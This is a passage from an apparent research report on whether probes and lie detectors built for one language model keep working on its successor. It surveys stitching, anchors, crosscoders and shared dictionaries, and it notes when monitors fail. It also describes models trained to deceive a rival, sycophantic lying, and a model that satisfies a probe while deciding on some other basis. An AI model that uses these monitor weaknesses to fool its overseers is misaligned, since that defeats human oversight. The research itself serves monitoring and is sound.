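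Researchers can reduce these problems by comparing networks only on closely related inputs. Koepke and colleagues did this by measuring distances only between detailed photo captions in the same category. Across six language models, these distances had rank correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. This is probably the best evidence here that language models share fine distinctions as well as broad ones. But the captions described ordinary photographs, and nobody was trying to deceive the models. A more useful test for overseers would collect borderline cases of tampering and check whether the successor model still separates them as its predecessor did.

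### Successive generations and performance beyond people's

None of these studies was designed to compare successive generations of one developer's language models. Within most of the language-model families they used, the models differ mainly in size. Bangachev and colleagues included release dates among the possible predictors of similarity across 435 pairs of representations, and found that similarity tended to be higher when both models were recent. This fits the prediction that newer models will resemble one another more, but it doesn't show that each new model resembles the one it replaces.

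The closest comparison is between DINOv2 and its successor, DINOv3, both vision models from Meta. Koepke and colleagues compared how far apart each model places ordinary photographs. They found a rank correlation of about 0.82 between the two models' distances, compared with about 0.95 for vision models from the same family. Under a standard statistical approximation, DINOv2 and DINOv3 would agree on which of two pairs of photographs is more alike about 81% of the time, and two models from the same family would agree about 90% of the time. DINOv3 kept most of DINOv2's arrangement of the photographs, but changed it more than a new model within the same family usually would. One pair of vision models is too little evidence for a general estimate.

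We have even less evidence about what happens once models surpass people. *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization in AI Models* (2026) found that as vision models perform better, their representations become more similar to one another and to activity in the human visual cortex. This is encouraging for models still learning distinctions people already make, but it isn't evidence about models that go beyond those distinctions. Huh and colleagues also acknowledge that developers often try to imitate human reasoning and performance, which could produce human-like representations even if other kinds of intelligence are possible. A successor that learned mainly from the results of its actions would be under less pressure to represent things as people do.

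All three explanations could still apply beyond human level, but they predict that capable models will converge with one another, not with people. If models are converging on reality, they should move away from human concepts wherever those concepts are wrong or too coarse. As chemists after Priestley came to agree about oxygen, they stopped using the concept of phlogiston. Two successor models could likewise have almost identical representations and both lack the concept used in their overseers' question.

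## Methods for mapping one model's internal space onto another's

Similarity scores such as CKA measure how alike two networks are, but a probe trained on one normally won't work on the other without a way to convert the second network's activations into the first's. Most conversion methods require both networks' activations on the same inputs. Unpaired alignment doesn't need matching inputs, and backward-compatible training changes how developers train the successor.

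### Model stitching

Model stitching joins the lower layers of one network, A, to the upper layers of another, B, through a small trained map. Researchers run both networks on the same text, record the activations at one layer of each, and fit the map to predict B's activations from A's. They usually choose an affine map, which multiplies the activations by a matrix P and adds a fixed list of numbers b, so that h_B ≈ h_A P + b. The map has to be simple because a large network could learn to do the task itself, and the stitched network's success would show little about A and B.

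Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, stitched small language models to larger ones from the same family. They trained two maps together, one from the small model to the large one and one back. The training minimised the squared error of each map, plus the error left after a round trip through both. They tested the maps by starting a computation in one model, finishing it in the other, and measuring the loss in predicting the next token (lower is better).

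| | GPT-2 small and medium | Pythia 70M and 160M | Gemma 2 2B and 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model alone | 3.07 | 3.60 | 2.52 |
| Large model alone | 2.77 | 3.14 | 2.36 |
| Small, finished by large | 3.08 | 3.99 | 3.28 |
| Large, finished by small | 3.35 | 4.21 | 2.73 |
| Small, to large and back | 3.07 | 3.62 | 2.53 |
| Large, to small and back | 2.81 | 3.29 | 2.66 |

The upper layers of GPT-2 medium did about as well on translated activations as GPT-2 small does alone, so the translation lost little of what the small model had computed. The Gemma hybrid did worse than either of the models it combined. Sending a small model's activations through the large model's space and back raised the loss by less than 1% in all three pairs, but sending Gemma 9B's activations through the 2B model's space and back raised its loss by 13%. A successor is often the larger model, so a developer who wants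 to use old tools on it often needs to map from the larger model's space to the smaller one's, which loses more information.

Once the map exists, a probe for the small model can read the large model's translated activations. Chen and colleagues tried this on eight classification datasets with the Pythia pair. Most probes carried over reasonably well, but those for code and for language failed until the researchers retrained them on the larger model's translated activations. The translation had therefore preserved the information, but the original probes could not extract it. But retraining needs labels, which overseers often lack.

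Steering vectors, directions that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour, also gave mixed results. A German vector from Gemma 2B made the 9B model answer in German on 83% of prompts, almost as often as the 9B model's own vector (85%). For Greek, the figures were 4% and 87%. Vectors for languages common in web text tended to transfer better, which fits the finding that networks differ more on rare words.

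Chen and colleagues also compared features for sentence structure, such as one that responds to the last comma in a list, with features for meaning. The structural features transferred fairly consistently, while the meaning features tended to transfer either well or badly. Chen and colleagues suggest that larger models may use their extra dimensions mostly for increasingly specific meanings. If so, stitching would be least reliable for the new distinctions that make up an ontology shift. Stitching might also work less well between model families, since every pair in the study shared a tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) and a training corpus.

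### Relative representations

Relative representations don't require a fitted map. Researchers choose a set of *anchors*, inputs that they run through both networks, and describe every other input by its similarity to each anchor. Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022), in *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, define the new description of an input x as

r(x) = (cos(e_x, e_a₁), cos(e_x, e_a₂), …, cos(e_x, e_aₖ))

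where e_x is the network's vector for x and a₁ to aₖ are the anchors. The cosine of two vectors is the sum of their entry-by-entry products divided by the product of their lengths. However wide the network is, the description has one number per anchor.

Suppose a predecessor represents each picture of a vehicle with two numbers and its successor uses three. The anchors are a bicycle, a car and a motorcycle, and the new input is a scooter.

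| Picture | Predecessor's vector | Successor's vector | Scooter's similarity to it, in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle | (1, 0) | (0, 0, −2) | 0.80 |
| Car | (0, 1) | (0, 2, 0) | 0.60 |
| Motorcycle | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 1.6, −1.2) | 0.96 |
| Scooter | (0.8, 0.6) | (0, 1.2, −1.6) | |

The successor's vectors are the predecessor's vectors rotated and doubled in length, so the angles between them are unchanged. The scooter's description is therefore (0.80, 0.60, 0.96) in both networks, and a classifier trained on these descriptions in one network works in the other.

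Shifting every vector by the same amount does change the angles. Adding 1 to both of the predecessor's numbers would raise the scooter's similarity to the bicycle from 0.80 to 0.97. Moschella and colleagues point out that networks commonly centre their vectors, which reduces this problem.

A distinction is harder to recover when none of the anchors show it. Suppose the successor uses its first number to record whether a scooter is electric, with 1.5 for electric and −1.5 for petrol. The first number is 0 for every anchor, so both kinds of scooter get the description (0.64, 0.48, 0.77). The classifier can't distinguish them, although the successor does.

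Moschella and colleagues tested the method on about 20,000 English words in two older sets of word vectors, FastText and Word2Vec. The original vectors had almost nothing in common. After conversion with 300 random anchors, a word's closest match in the other set was usually the word itself, but its ten nearest neighbours in the two sets overlapped by only 34% to 39%. The conversion is therefore good enough to look words up, but matched words could still differ considerably in meaning. *Improving Relative Representations with Learned Anchors and Whitened Inner Products* (2026) proposes learning the anchors instead of drawing them at random.

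Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, adapted the method to language models. Comparing two models normally requires deciding which layer of one corresponds to which layer of the other. They avoided this choice by joining the activations of all layers into one vector before measuring its angle to each anchor. They found some evidence that the anchors need not be word-for-word identical across models. They also reported that a transferred probe can fail even when a new probe could easily detect the same property in the target model, so a failed transfer doesn't show that the successor has lost a concept.

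### Alignment without matching inputs

Anchors and stitching rely on inputs that both networks have processed. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang et al., 2025) removes this requirement for text-embedding models. Its method, vec2vec, takes a million vectors from each of two models, computed from different passages, and learns to translate between the two spaces from the shapes of the two collections. The motivating case is an attack in which someone steals a database of vectors but has no access to the model that made them.

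Small adapter networks map each model's vectors into and out of a shared space. Another network is trained to distinguish translated vectors from real ones, while the adapters are trained to produce translations that it misclassifies as real. The adapters are also trained to return a vector nearly unchanged after a round trip and to preserve the similarities between pairs of vectors.

These requirements don't always determine the right translation. If vectors for cats and dogs formed clusters of the same shape, equally far from everything else, a translator could swap the clusters when mapping into the other space and swap them back when mapping in return. It would meet every requirement while mistranslating every cat and dog vector. Field's example of foreigners with two square roots of −1 poses the same difficulty. Real collections of text are much less symmetrical, which is presumably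 why the method works.

The translation method worked well on passages like those it had trained on. Jha and colleagues tested 20 translations between five models, checking whether each translated vector was closer to its true counterpart than to any other vector in a batch of 8,192. Success rates ranged from 82% to 100%, though six of the translations were easy because the untranslated vectors already matched at least 99% of the time. Medical records were much harder, for example when translating from a model called GTR to one called E5.

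| Test passages | Average cosine with the true vector | True vector ranked first | Average rank of the true vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions and Wikipedia answers | 0.83 | 84% | 2.9 |
| Tweets | 0.80 | 53% | 13.4 |
| Medical records | 0.82 | 1% | 1,414 |

The average cosine hardly moved while the translation became almost useless for identifying a record. A baseline that matched the first set of passages little better than at random also scored 0.83, so for this pair a high cosine is almost no evidence of a good translation. E5 probably gives most passages similar vectors, so a translator can come close to all of them without distinguishing one patient from another. Overseers who judged a map by its average error could likewise accept one that loses such distinctions.

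Training was also unstable, and Jha and colleagues kept the best of several attempts. A later method, *mini-vec2vec* (2025), uses linear transformations instead. Developers who own both models can run the same inputs through each, so they have little reason to use unpaired alignment. It matters here mainly as evidence that two embedding models can share enough structure to train a translator without matching inputs.

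### Crosscoders

A stitch converts whole vectors without identifying the concepts in them. A *crosscoder* learns one list of features for two models. It reads both models' activations on the same text, selects a few features from the list, and uses them to reconstruct both sets of activations. Each feature i has a direction in each model, dᵢᴬ and dᵢᴮ, and the lengths of these directions indicate how much each model uses it:

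Rᵢ = ‖dᵢᴬ‖ / (‖dᵢᴬ‖ + ‖dᵢᴮ‖)

A value near 0.5 suggests that both models have the feature, a value near 1 that only model A has it, and a value near 0 that only model B has it.

The first crosscoders kept their descriptions short with a penalty on each feature's activation multiplied by ‖dᵢᴬ‖ + ‖dᵢᴮ‖. Minder and colleagues showed in 2025 that this penalty can make shared concepts look exclusive to one model. It can shrink one model's direction to zero even though that model uses the concept. It can also split a shared concept into two features, one for each model. If both directions have length 1, the penalty is 2f for one shared feature with activation f, and f for each of two separate features, so merging the two does not reduce the total. Later versions allow only a fixed number of active features. A split concept then takes up two places instead of one, so training favours merging the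 pair.

Crosscoders also have the opposite bias, towards shared features, because a feature that helps to reconstruct both models reduces the total error more than one that helps with a single model. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) reports this bias in the first crosscoder comparison of models with different architectures, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. Among the 500 features most specific to Llama, R averaged only 0.89.

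Their correction reserves part of the list for each model. A feature reserved for Llama can't contribute to reconstructing Qwen, so training doesn't push it to become shared. In a synthetic test with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of them exclusive to one model, this version found more of the exclusive concepts but generally raised more false alarms. False alarms are hard to avoid because training has to fill the reserved places even if the two models share everything.

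The comparison reserved 5% of its features for those exclusive to one model, and these included a Qwen feature for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party and a Llama feature for American exceptionalism. Strengthening either feature changed its own model's answers as expected but had almost no effect in the other model. A second comparison found an unexpected feature in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B that controls refusals on copyright grounds. But most of the reserved features did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour. The Communist Party feature appeared in all five runs with different settings or random seeds, and the American exceptionalism feature appeared in four.

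Jiralerspong and Bricken also warn that when a feature is exclusive to one model, the concept it represents is not necessarily exclusive too. Llama may well have the concept of agreeing with the Communist Party but spread it over several directions, or encode it in a way that no linear map can match. A crosscoder therefore can't distinguish a concept that the successor has split from one that it has lost, in the terms used for the vault camera. Their method also performed poorly in preliminary comparisons of a base model with its fine-tuned version, and many successors are made by fine-tuning.

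### Reusing a dictionary of features

Overseers could label one model's features once and apply the labels to later models, instead of learning a new list for every pair of models. The simplest version takes a sparse autoencoder trained on a base model and runs it unchanged on a chat model fine-tuned from that base model. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) summarises two studies of this.

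Kissane and colleagues replaced a chat model's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction and measured how much of the model's ability to predict text remained. For Mistral-7B, the base model's autoencoder preserved 98.85%, and one trained on the chat model preserved 99.01%. For the first Gemma 2B model, the base autoencoder reconstructed the chat model's activations poorly. Galichin and colleagues tested pairs from three other families and found reconstructions 7% to 8% worse. The base models' features remained relevant in the chat models but fired in different patterns, which they call feature drift.

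Feature drift is worrying for honesty checks because a reconstruction can be accurate even when a feature's label is out of date. The concept changed in the same way in the successor that kept the word "tampered" but applied it to every camera without a live view.

A more ambitious version trains the dictionary on several models from the start. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) built one dictionary for four models of about a billion parameters each, from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Gemma families. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, and during training the models jointly determine which features to use for each piece of text. In half the cases, one randomly chosen model determines the features alone, so that the dictionary also works with one model at a time. The shared dictionary explained 80.3% of the variation in the activations on average, compared with 83.1% for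 a separate autoencoder per model.

Ognev and colleagues then froze the dictionary and attached new models by training only an encoder and a decoder for each. Hunyuan-1.8B, which Tencent released after the dictionary was trained, did slightly better with it than with its own autoencoder. Qwen3.5-2B, whose architecture differs from those of the first four models, reached 97% of its own autoencoder's score.

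These are the most encouraging results for anyone who hopes to label concepts once and keep the labels, but they have limits that matter for a successor. Only about a tenth of the shared labels the researchers evaluated described their features clearly, though the clear ones transferred well. The models also used the same features somewhat differently. Scores for how each feature responds to inputs and affects outputs correlated across models at only about 0.5.

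The method for adding new models could also hide a shift. For half of the training, the features come from the older models, and the new model's decoder has to work with them. This is a good way to obtain a common vocabulary, but it resembles using the predecessor's answers as labels. If the older models represent a taped photograph as a diamond, the new encoder and decoder will be trained to do the same.

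### Backward-compatible training

All of these methods begin with two finished models. Backward-compatible training instead shapes the successor so that the old tools keep working. It comes from image retrieval, where a company may store vectors for billions of pictures and would have to recompute them all whenever it replaced the model. Shen, Xiong and colleagues introduced it in *Towards Backward-Compatible Representation Learning* (2020). They train the new network φ with two classifiers at once:

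L = L_new(w, φ) + λ L_old(w_old, φ)

The first term is the ordinary error of the new network with its new classifier w. The second is the error of the old classifier, w_old, on the new network's vectors. Training can't change w_old, so the new network must learn to produce vectors that the old classifier can use. λ sets how much the second term counts. For people or objects that the old classifier never covered, the researchers could build a stand-in from the old network's average vector for each one.

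In face recognition, vectors from an ordinary new network were useless for searching a collection that the old network had encoded. A backward-compatible network searched it more accurately than the old network had. But on a freshly encoded collection, it was somewhat less accurate than a new network trained without the compatibility constraint.

The vault camera example shows how such a loss of accuracy can arise. Suppose a network has one number to describe the camera, and each classifier applies a single cut-off to it. The old classifier detects whether anyone tampered with the camera, and the new one must detect whether the camera is running. All four combinations of the two answers occur, but two cut-offs divide a line into only three parts, so the network must get some cases wrong. With a second number, it could record both answers perfectly.

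Zhou and colleagues found in *BT²* (2022) that extra dimensions help, but they also had to transform the space so that old and new information did not interfere. *Forward Compatible Training* (Ramanujan et al., 2022) instead stores extra information about each picture when the old model encodes it. A later map can use this information to convert the old vectors, so the new model can train without the constraint. For language models, *MUSCLE* (Echterhoff et al., 2024) trains an updated model to avoid mistakes on questions that its predecessor answered correctly. This preserves answers but not necessarily representations.

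Developers could add an old honesty probe, w_old, to a successor's training in the same way. The successor would then learn to satisfy the probe on the labelled cases, but this wouldn't guarantee that it keeps the concept behind the probe. A network trained to produce a particular probe score may learn to produce it separately from whatever it uses to decide what to do.

### What a good map leaves out

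A simple map that works on new inputs is evidence that both models encode the same information in a similarly accessible form. It doesn't show that the successor uses the information. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) gives a formal example of a network in which a probe finds information that plays no part in the output. The paper's stronger test copies part of one run's computation into another run. Suppose a network adds three numbers, and researchers think a certain group of neurons holds the sum of the first two. They run it on 1, 2 and 3, but replace those neurons' activations with the ones from a run on 4, 5 and 6. If they are right, the network should output 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. Overseers could test a translated concept such as "tampered" in the same way.

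Even a map that passes this test covers only what the two models have in common. Gemma 2 9B has 3,584 numbers at each layer and the 2B model has 2,304, so any linear map down must discard at least 1,280 directions. Researchers can measure what is missing by sending the successor's activations down and back up again and subtracting the result from the original:

remainder = h_B − T↑(T↓(h_B))

A small average remainder can hide a large loss in rare cases, as it did for the power cuts. A large remainder is also ambiguous, because most of it can come from the limits of autoencoders. SharedSAE left 19.7% of the variation unexplained, but the separate autoencoders left 16.9%, so sharing a dictionary added only 2.8 percentage points.

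The remainder is more useful when examined case by case. In the customer database, the successor represents both r (whether an outsider can recover the records) and a (whether an outsider holds an account), while the predecessor represents only a. If r and a agree in all the text used to fit the maps, many downward maps fit equally well. The one with the smallest weights takes the average, (r + a)/2, and the matching upward map uses that value for both r and a. In ordinary cases, where r and a agree, the remainder is zero. For the outside firm that pieced the records together, r is 1 and a is 0, so the predecessor's tools receive 0.5 and the remainder is (0.5, −0.5). An alarm on unusual remainders would catch this case, but in a real network it would also go off for many harmless ones, such as text on a subject that the successor represents in detail and the predecessor barely represents.

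## Whether internal honesty detectors still work on a successor model

A developer can run the predecessor's probe directly on the successor, without fitting a map between the two models. This works surprisingly often, but how much it helps with honesty depends on what the probe detects. Researchers have tried it with probes for harmful requests, true statements, correct answers and lies the model was told to tell, and success with one of these is little evidence that the others will transfer.

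### What reusing a probe assumes

A linear probe multiplies a model's activations at one layer by a list of weights, w, and adds the results to get a score. The cat probe took its weights from an average. The usual method, logistic regression, instead learns the weights and an offset from a few hundred inputs labelled "yes" or "no". With the offset added, a score of zero means a 50% probability of "yes". Using the probe as an alarm also requires choosing a threshold.

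Anyone who reuses the probe unchanged assumes that the successor has as many numbers at that layer as the old model, still separates the two kinds of case along w, and produces scores in the same range. Most studies test only the separation, using the *AUROC*, which is the chance that a random "yes" case scores above a random "no" case (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). If every score rises by the same amount, the AUROC stays the same, but false alarms increase at the same threshold.

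### A large rotation with little loss

Tsatsos tested probes meant to detect harmful requests on four base models, trained only to predict text, and on two successors of each. One successor was distilled, which here means fine-tuned on reasoning written by a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1. The other was the developer's own chat model, trained to follow requests (*instruction tuning*). The probes were trained on 450 prompts in XSTest, a test set where safe and unsafe requests share alarming words, as in killing a Python process and killing a person.

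Tsatsos also measured the *harm direction*, which runs from a model's average activation on safe prompts to its average on unsafe ones, and how far it rotated in each successor.

| Base model | AUROC on the base | On the distilled successor | Rotation | On the chat successor | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.875 | 34.9° | 0.872 | 33.6° |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.897 | 35.1° | 0.925 | 24.2° |
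| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.903 | 31.2° | 0.926 | 17.4° |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.942 | 30.5° | 0.938 | 17.1° |

The harm direction turned by 17° to 35°, yet the AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. A probe can still work after such a rotation because its score depends only on the part of the activations that lies along its weights. Suppose a model has two activations per prompt, and unsafe prompts differ from safe ones by (2, 0) on average. In the successor, the average difference is (2, 1.2). The harm direction has turned by 31°, but the average score from a probe with weights (1, 0) is still 2 higher for unsafe prompts than for safe ones.

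The successors also separated safe from unsafe requests slightly better than the base models did, which made up for some of the loss. If each class forms a round cloud of points and a rotation by θ affects the probe fully, the probe keeps cos θ of the separation, which is 86% for the distilled 32B model. A new probe trained on that model has an AUROC of 0.958, and 86% of that separation corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.93. The old probe scored about 0.93 on the base model and 0.942 when reused on the distilled model.

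The angle between two models' directions is therefore a poor guide to whether a probe still works. Distillation rotated the harm direction and unrelated directions by similar amounts. Tsatsos tested 38 unrelated directions, built from labels such as whether a prompt begins with "How". Models trained only by reinforcement learning had barely changed in a preliminary run, so Tsatsos left them out. This is some evidence that reinforcement learning, at least in those open models, preserves representations better than distillation does.

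A probe that had learned only to spot alarming words would also keep working on a new model, but it would be no better than a word filter. On XSTest, the best text-only classifier scored 0.728, well below the probes. On OR-Bench, another set of prompts, the probes' lead shrank to between 0.03 and 0.20.

At their default threshold, the probes also flagged 29% to 42% of the benign OR-Bench prompts that sound harmful. On the distilled models, they flagged 38% to 68%, even though the AUROC on OR-Bench changed by at most 0.042. A general rise in scores would explain this. An auditor who checked only the AUROC would have missed the increase in false alarms.

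### How fine-tuning makes a probe stale

*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) found less reassuring results with smaller changes to the model. The study froze probes for four prompt properties on two chat models, then updated the models in twelve ways. Quantization, which stores parameters less precisely to save memory, lowered the probes' AUROC by 0.05 or more in only 1% to 3% of cases. Fine-tuning with small added matrices did so in 43% to 54% of cases.

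Results varied widely across the four properties. Fine-tuning and quantization together caused such a drop in 57% of cases for probes that detected personal information, but in only 8% for probes trained on XSTest. This partly reconciles the two studies, because Tsatsos used XSTest. Tsatsos also chose the best layer for each probe, while Duan tested six fixed layers, including some where the probes were more fragile. The finding that probes survive distillation may therefore not extend to other properties.

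A small fall in AUROC can hide a larger practical loss. For probes that detected high-stakes requests, the median AUROC fell by only 0.014, but the median share of real cases they caught at a 1% false-alarm rate fell by about 12 percentage points. Overseers who receive millions of messages a day need a false-alarm rate at least that low.

New probes trained on the updated models recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance in Duan's tests, so the information had usually survived. A second repair needed no labels. It fitted a map from the updated model's activations back to the original's on the same prompts, then applied the old probe. This repaired all 111 cases that needed it, by a lenient standard that required recovering only half of the lost AUROC. The probes for personal information did return to about 0.86, their original level. However, nobody would notice that a probe had failed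 without testing it again.

The four properties in Duan's study concern what a user asks, while an honesty check concerns what the model believes or reports. *Social Priors* (2026) comes closer by testing a direction that indicates whether a simple statement is true. The researchers fitted the direction once on Qwen3-32B and reused it unchanged in 15 models built on that model, where its AUROC was between 0.94 and 1.00. At a 1% false alarm rate, however, it caught a median of only 50% of cases, and that figure is rough because the test had only 200 statements.

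Truth probes of this kind generally detect more than wording. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) trained classifiers on wording alone and found that they did little better than chance on most datasets of true and false statements. In one test, published probes trained on statements about cities were 96% and 99% accurate on negated statements about translations, while the wording classifier was 50% accurate.

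Much of the change in a probe's direction may happen early in a model's development. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) tracked a probe for whether a model recognises that it is being tested, rather than for honesty. In two sizes of the Olmo model, the probe's direction after further training was about 44° and 34° from its direction in the base model, but it moved by less than 4° between the later stages of training. A successor made by a little more fine-tuning could therefore be much easier to monitor with existing detectors than one made from a new base.

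Results on individual parts of a network also suggest that ancestry matters. *The Truth Stays in the Family* (Choi, Choi and colleagues, 2026) scored each *attention head*, a component that moves information between positions in a text, by how well a probe on its output could tell answers supported by the given context from invented ones. The scores in a base model and its descendants correlated at 0.77 to 0.98 on comparable data. Between Vicuna-7B and the unrelated Mistral-7B, the correlation was at most 0.08. Mistral may still have the information in different heads, because nothing in training would make the tenth head of one model do the same job as the tenth head of another.

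### Probes carried between unrelated models

A detector can't rely on inherited directions when the successor is trained from scratch. When Bakker and Louizos applied ordinary probes from Llama-3.1-8B to Mistral-7B and vice versa, the probes performed at chance, although the two models have the same number of layers and the same width. The probes did transfer once the researchers described every input by its angles to a shared set of anchor texts.

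The main probes predicted which option in a multiple-choice question was correct, using the activations just before the model answered. On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, the average AUROC was 0.962 when the probe came from the same model and 0.959 when it came from a different one. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, the average fell from 0.891 to 0.725.

Most of the TruthfulQA loss came from one small model, Llama-3.2-3B, which answered those questions least accurately. Every probe trained on another model performed close to chance on it, but a probe trained on Llama-3.2-3B itself worked well, so the model still represented which answer was correct, in a form the other probes couldn't detect.

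One possible reason is that the imported probes had partly learned to detect which option a model was about to choose. An accurate model nearly always chooses the correct option, so the chosen and correct options are hard to tell apart. In a model that often chooses the misconception, a probe for the chosen option would do badly at finding the correct one. Bakker and Louizos also found that probes for the chosen option transferred almost perfectly, and that probes for the correct option transferred better to models that answered more accurately. Both results are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it.

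Probes also transferred poorly in mathematics. Probes from other models that predicted whether a partly written solution would turn out to be correct scored only 0.524 on OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, while a probe newly trained on that model scored about 0.785. Unlike the models the probes came from, GPT-OSS sends each token through only some of its parts, but the researchers couldn't tell whether this caused the failure. Probes for the correct answer to trivia questions transferred well to the same model, so successful transfer for one property is a poor reason to trust probes for other properties.

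The direction of transfer seems to matter too. On MMLU, a probe from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model scored 0.948 on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, close to the 0.960 scored by the larger model's own probe. The larger model's probe scored near chance on the smaller model. This is encouraging for overseers, who will usually need to move a probe from a weaker model to a stronger one. But MMLU contains only questions whose answers people already know, so these results don't test whether a probe transfers on questions people can't answer.

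Bakker and Louizos repeated part of Duan's test. They trained safety probes on XSTest, then fine-tuned two Qwen models to change what the models refused. The anchored probes that combined all layers held up better than ordinary ones. XSTest was the easiest of Duan's four cases, so it would be more informative to repeat the test with personal information, where ordinary probes failed most often.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, used a linear map, fitted on neutral text, instead of anchors to convert activations between three models from different families, with 8 to 12 billion parameters. Transferred probes for truthfulness and sentiment kept 81% to 91% of their performance above chance. For example, if a model's own probe had an AUROC of 0.90, a transferred probe that kept 85% would score 0.5 + 0.85 × 0.4 = 0.84.

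Sadeghi and Becker also took their truthfulness examples from TruthfulQA, where Bakker and Louizos had found the largest loss. But their probes classified written answers as true or false, while Bakker and Louizos's probes identified the correct answer before the model had given one. An honesty check on what a model believes but hasn't said is closer to Bakker and Louizos's task, which transferred worse.

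### Lie detectors across model families

*Rift* (Nyoma, 2026) makes the strongest claim about deception. Nyoma told three small models from different families to give false answers in a role-play, then trained probes to distinguish these lies from honest answers. With 48 shared anchors, a probe trained on one family detected lies in another with a mean AUROC of 0.933. The mean was still 0.821 when the probe was trained on role-play lies and tested on lies from a bluffing game, or the reverse.

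These results need more support because they rest on 24 simple facts and on models with at most 3.8 billion parameters, and no independent team appears to have replicated them. The prompts requesting lies were also longer than the honest prompts. When Nyoma padded the honest prompts to the same length, the probe still transferred between Qwen and SmolLM2, with an AUROC of 0.87 to 0.90. But the AUROC from Qwen to Phi-3 fell from 0.96 to nearly 0, meaning the probe ranked almost every honest answer as more deceptive than the lies. The padding itself affected Phi-3 unusually strongly, so the cause of this drop remains unclear.

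Unrelated models are also unlikely to share one signature of deception, since even a single model doesn't have one signature for every kind. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) trained probes on one kind of deception and tested them on others in the same model. One of these probes scored 0.854 on examples from MASK, the honesty benchmark, in a model with 4 billion parameters, but only 0.222 in a model with 27 billion. Choosing a better layer did not help. The paper's conclusion is that larger models represent different kinds of deception more separately than smaller ones do.

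Nyoma's probes may have succeeded partly because role-play and bluffing are similar requests, and partly because small models distinguish less between kinds of lie. If this trend with size continues, an old lie detector could work less well on a successor that draws distinctions its predecessor did not.

### When the truth and the expected answer always agree

If the true answer and the answer people expect are the same in every example used to train a probe, the probe could have learned to detect either one. Even perfect accuracy on similar examples would not show which.

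*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) calls this *perfect aliasing* and demonstrates it with a game. A model sees a secret bit and must report it truthfully to an ally but report the opposite to a rival. With an ally, the true bit and the expected answer are always equal, so training a probe on those conversations produces the same probe whichever one is used as the label. The two labels are always opposite with a rival, so the probe's AUROC for the expected answer is one minus its AUROC for the truth.

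The researcher rewarded Gemma-2-9B for playing the game until it lied to every rival. A probe trained only on conversations with allies then had an AUROC of 0.006 for the truth in conversations with rivals. This does not show that the model had learned to hide the truth from the probe, because the same result means the probe had an AUROC of 0.994 for the expected answer. Another probe, trained on both kinds of conversation, identified the true bit perfectly from the same activations.

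That probe also had about twice as many training examples, so the comparison doesn't show how much separating the labels helped. The prompt also stated the secret bit, so the probe may have read a stored copy of it. When the model had to work out the bit by comparing two numbers, a probe could still recover it, but only from deeper layers. Jayabahu could not train a model to deceive reliably in that version, so the most striking result comes only from the simpler game.

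Overseers can keep an old probe or train a new one on the successor, but aliasing makes both risky. In another experiment, Jayabahu kept one Llama model fixed and changed only its instructions. For one set of instructions, a new probe trained on conversations with allies and an old probe carried over from different instructions were both perfect with allies. With rivals, the old probe scored 0.986 for the truth and the new one scored 0.080. But when Jayabahu applied probes from the game with a stated bit to the version where the model had to infer it, one of them fell to 0.282, while a new probe reached 1.000.

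Prompts have a similar effect on probes for ordinary true statements. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that probes trained on bare statements often pointed in a very different direction from probes trained with a prompt asking the model to judge whether the statement was correct. Even within one model, probes trained in one setting didn't consistently work in the other.

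A change of model can turn this hidden ambiguity into an error. In the customer database example, the predecessor represents only accounts, so a probe for access can't track anything else. The successor also represents recoverable records, and the labelled cases don't determine which of the two an old or newly trained probe will track. If the probe tracks accounts, it has the same fault as a human simulator but will still pass every ordinary test.

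Training can move a model's representations of different kinds of honesty further apart. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) compared probes for several kinds of truth with probes for sycophantic lying, in which a model tells users what they want to hear. In base models, each kind of probe worked fairly well on the other's examples. In the chat models made from them, the probes transferred much less well, and their directions were further apart. A developer who found that a truth probe caught sycophantic lying in a base model could therefore be wrong to rely on it in the chat model.

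In the same study, a probe trained on all the kinds of truth together did well on each of them, which is somewhat encouraging. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) found something similar for correct answers. Probes trained only on TruthfulQA scored 0.39 to 0.66 on other sets of questions, and adding other datasets to the training helped considerably in the chat models tested. Varied training data helps because the property of interest is then less likely to always coincide with something else. But as Jayabahu acknowledges, training a lie detector this way requires labelled examples of deception, which a developer may not have for a model that nobody has yet caught deceiving.

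### Old labels on new models

Most of the models in these studies have between 1 and 32 billion parameters. Probes stayed accurate most reliably on successors that were fine-tuned or distilled from the model the probe came from. The unrelated models were mostly similar in ability. The jump from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters was larger, but both models belonged to the same family and the questions came from school and university subjects. None of these studies tested a successor that combines a new base, a new architecture and much greater ability, as a frontier developer's next model may.

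The labels are a more serious limitation than the size of the models. "Harmful", "true" and "correct" are human distinctions, and researchers could score the probes only on cases where people had already decided which label applied. High transfer is good evidence that a successor still encodes the old distinction on such cases, and overseers should want that evidence before they trust an old probe. But nobody has decided whether the outside firm that pieced together the customer records through a chatbot had "access" to them. The old probe and a new one will both score that case, with no label to show which score, if either, is correct.

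## Reporting concepts that the overseers do not have

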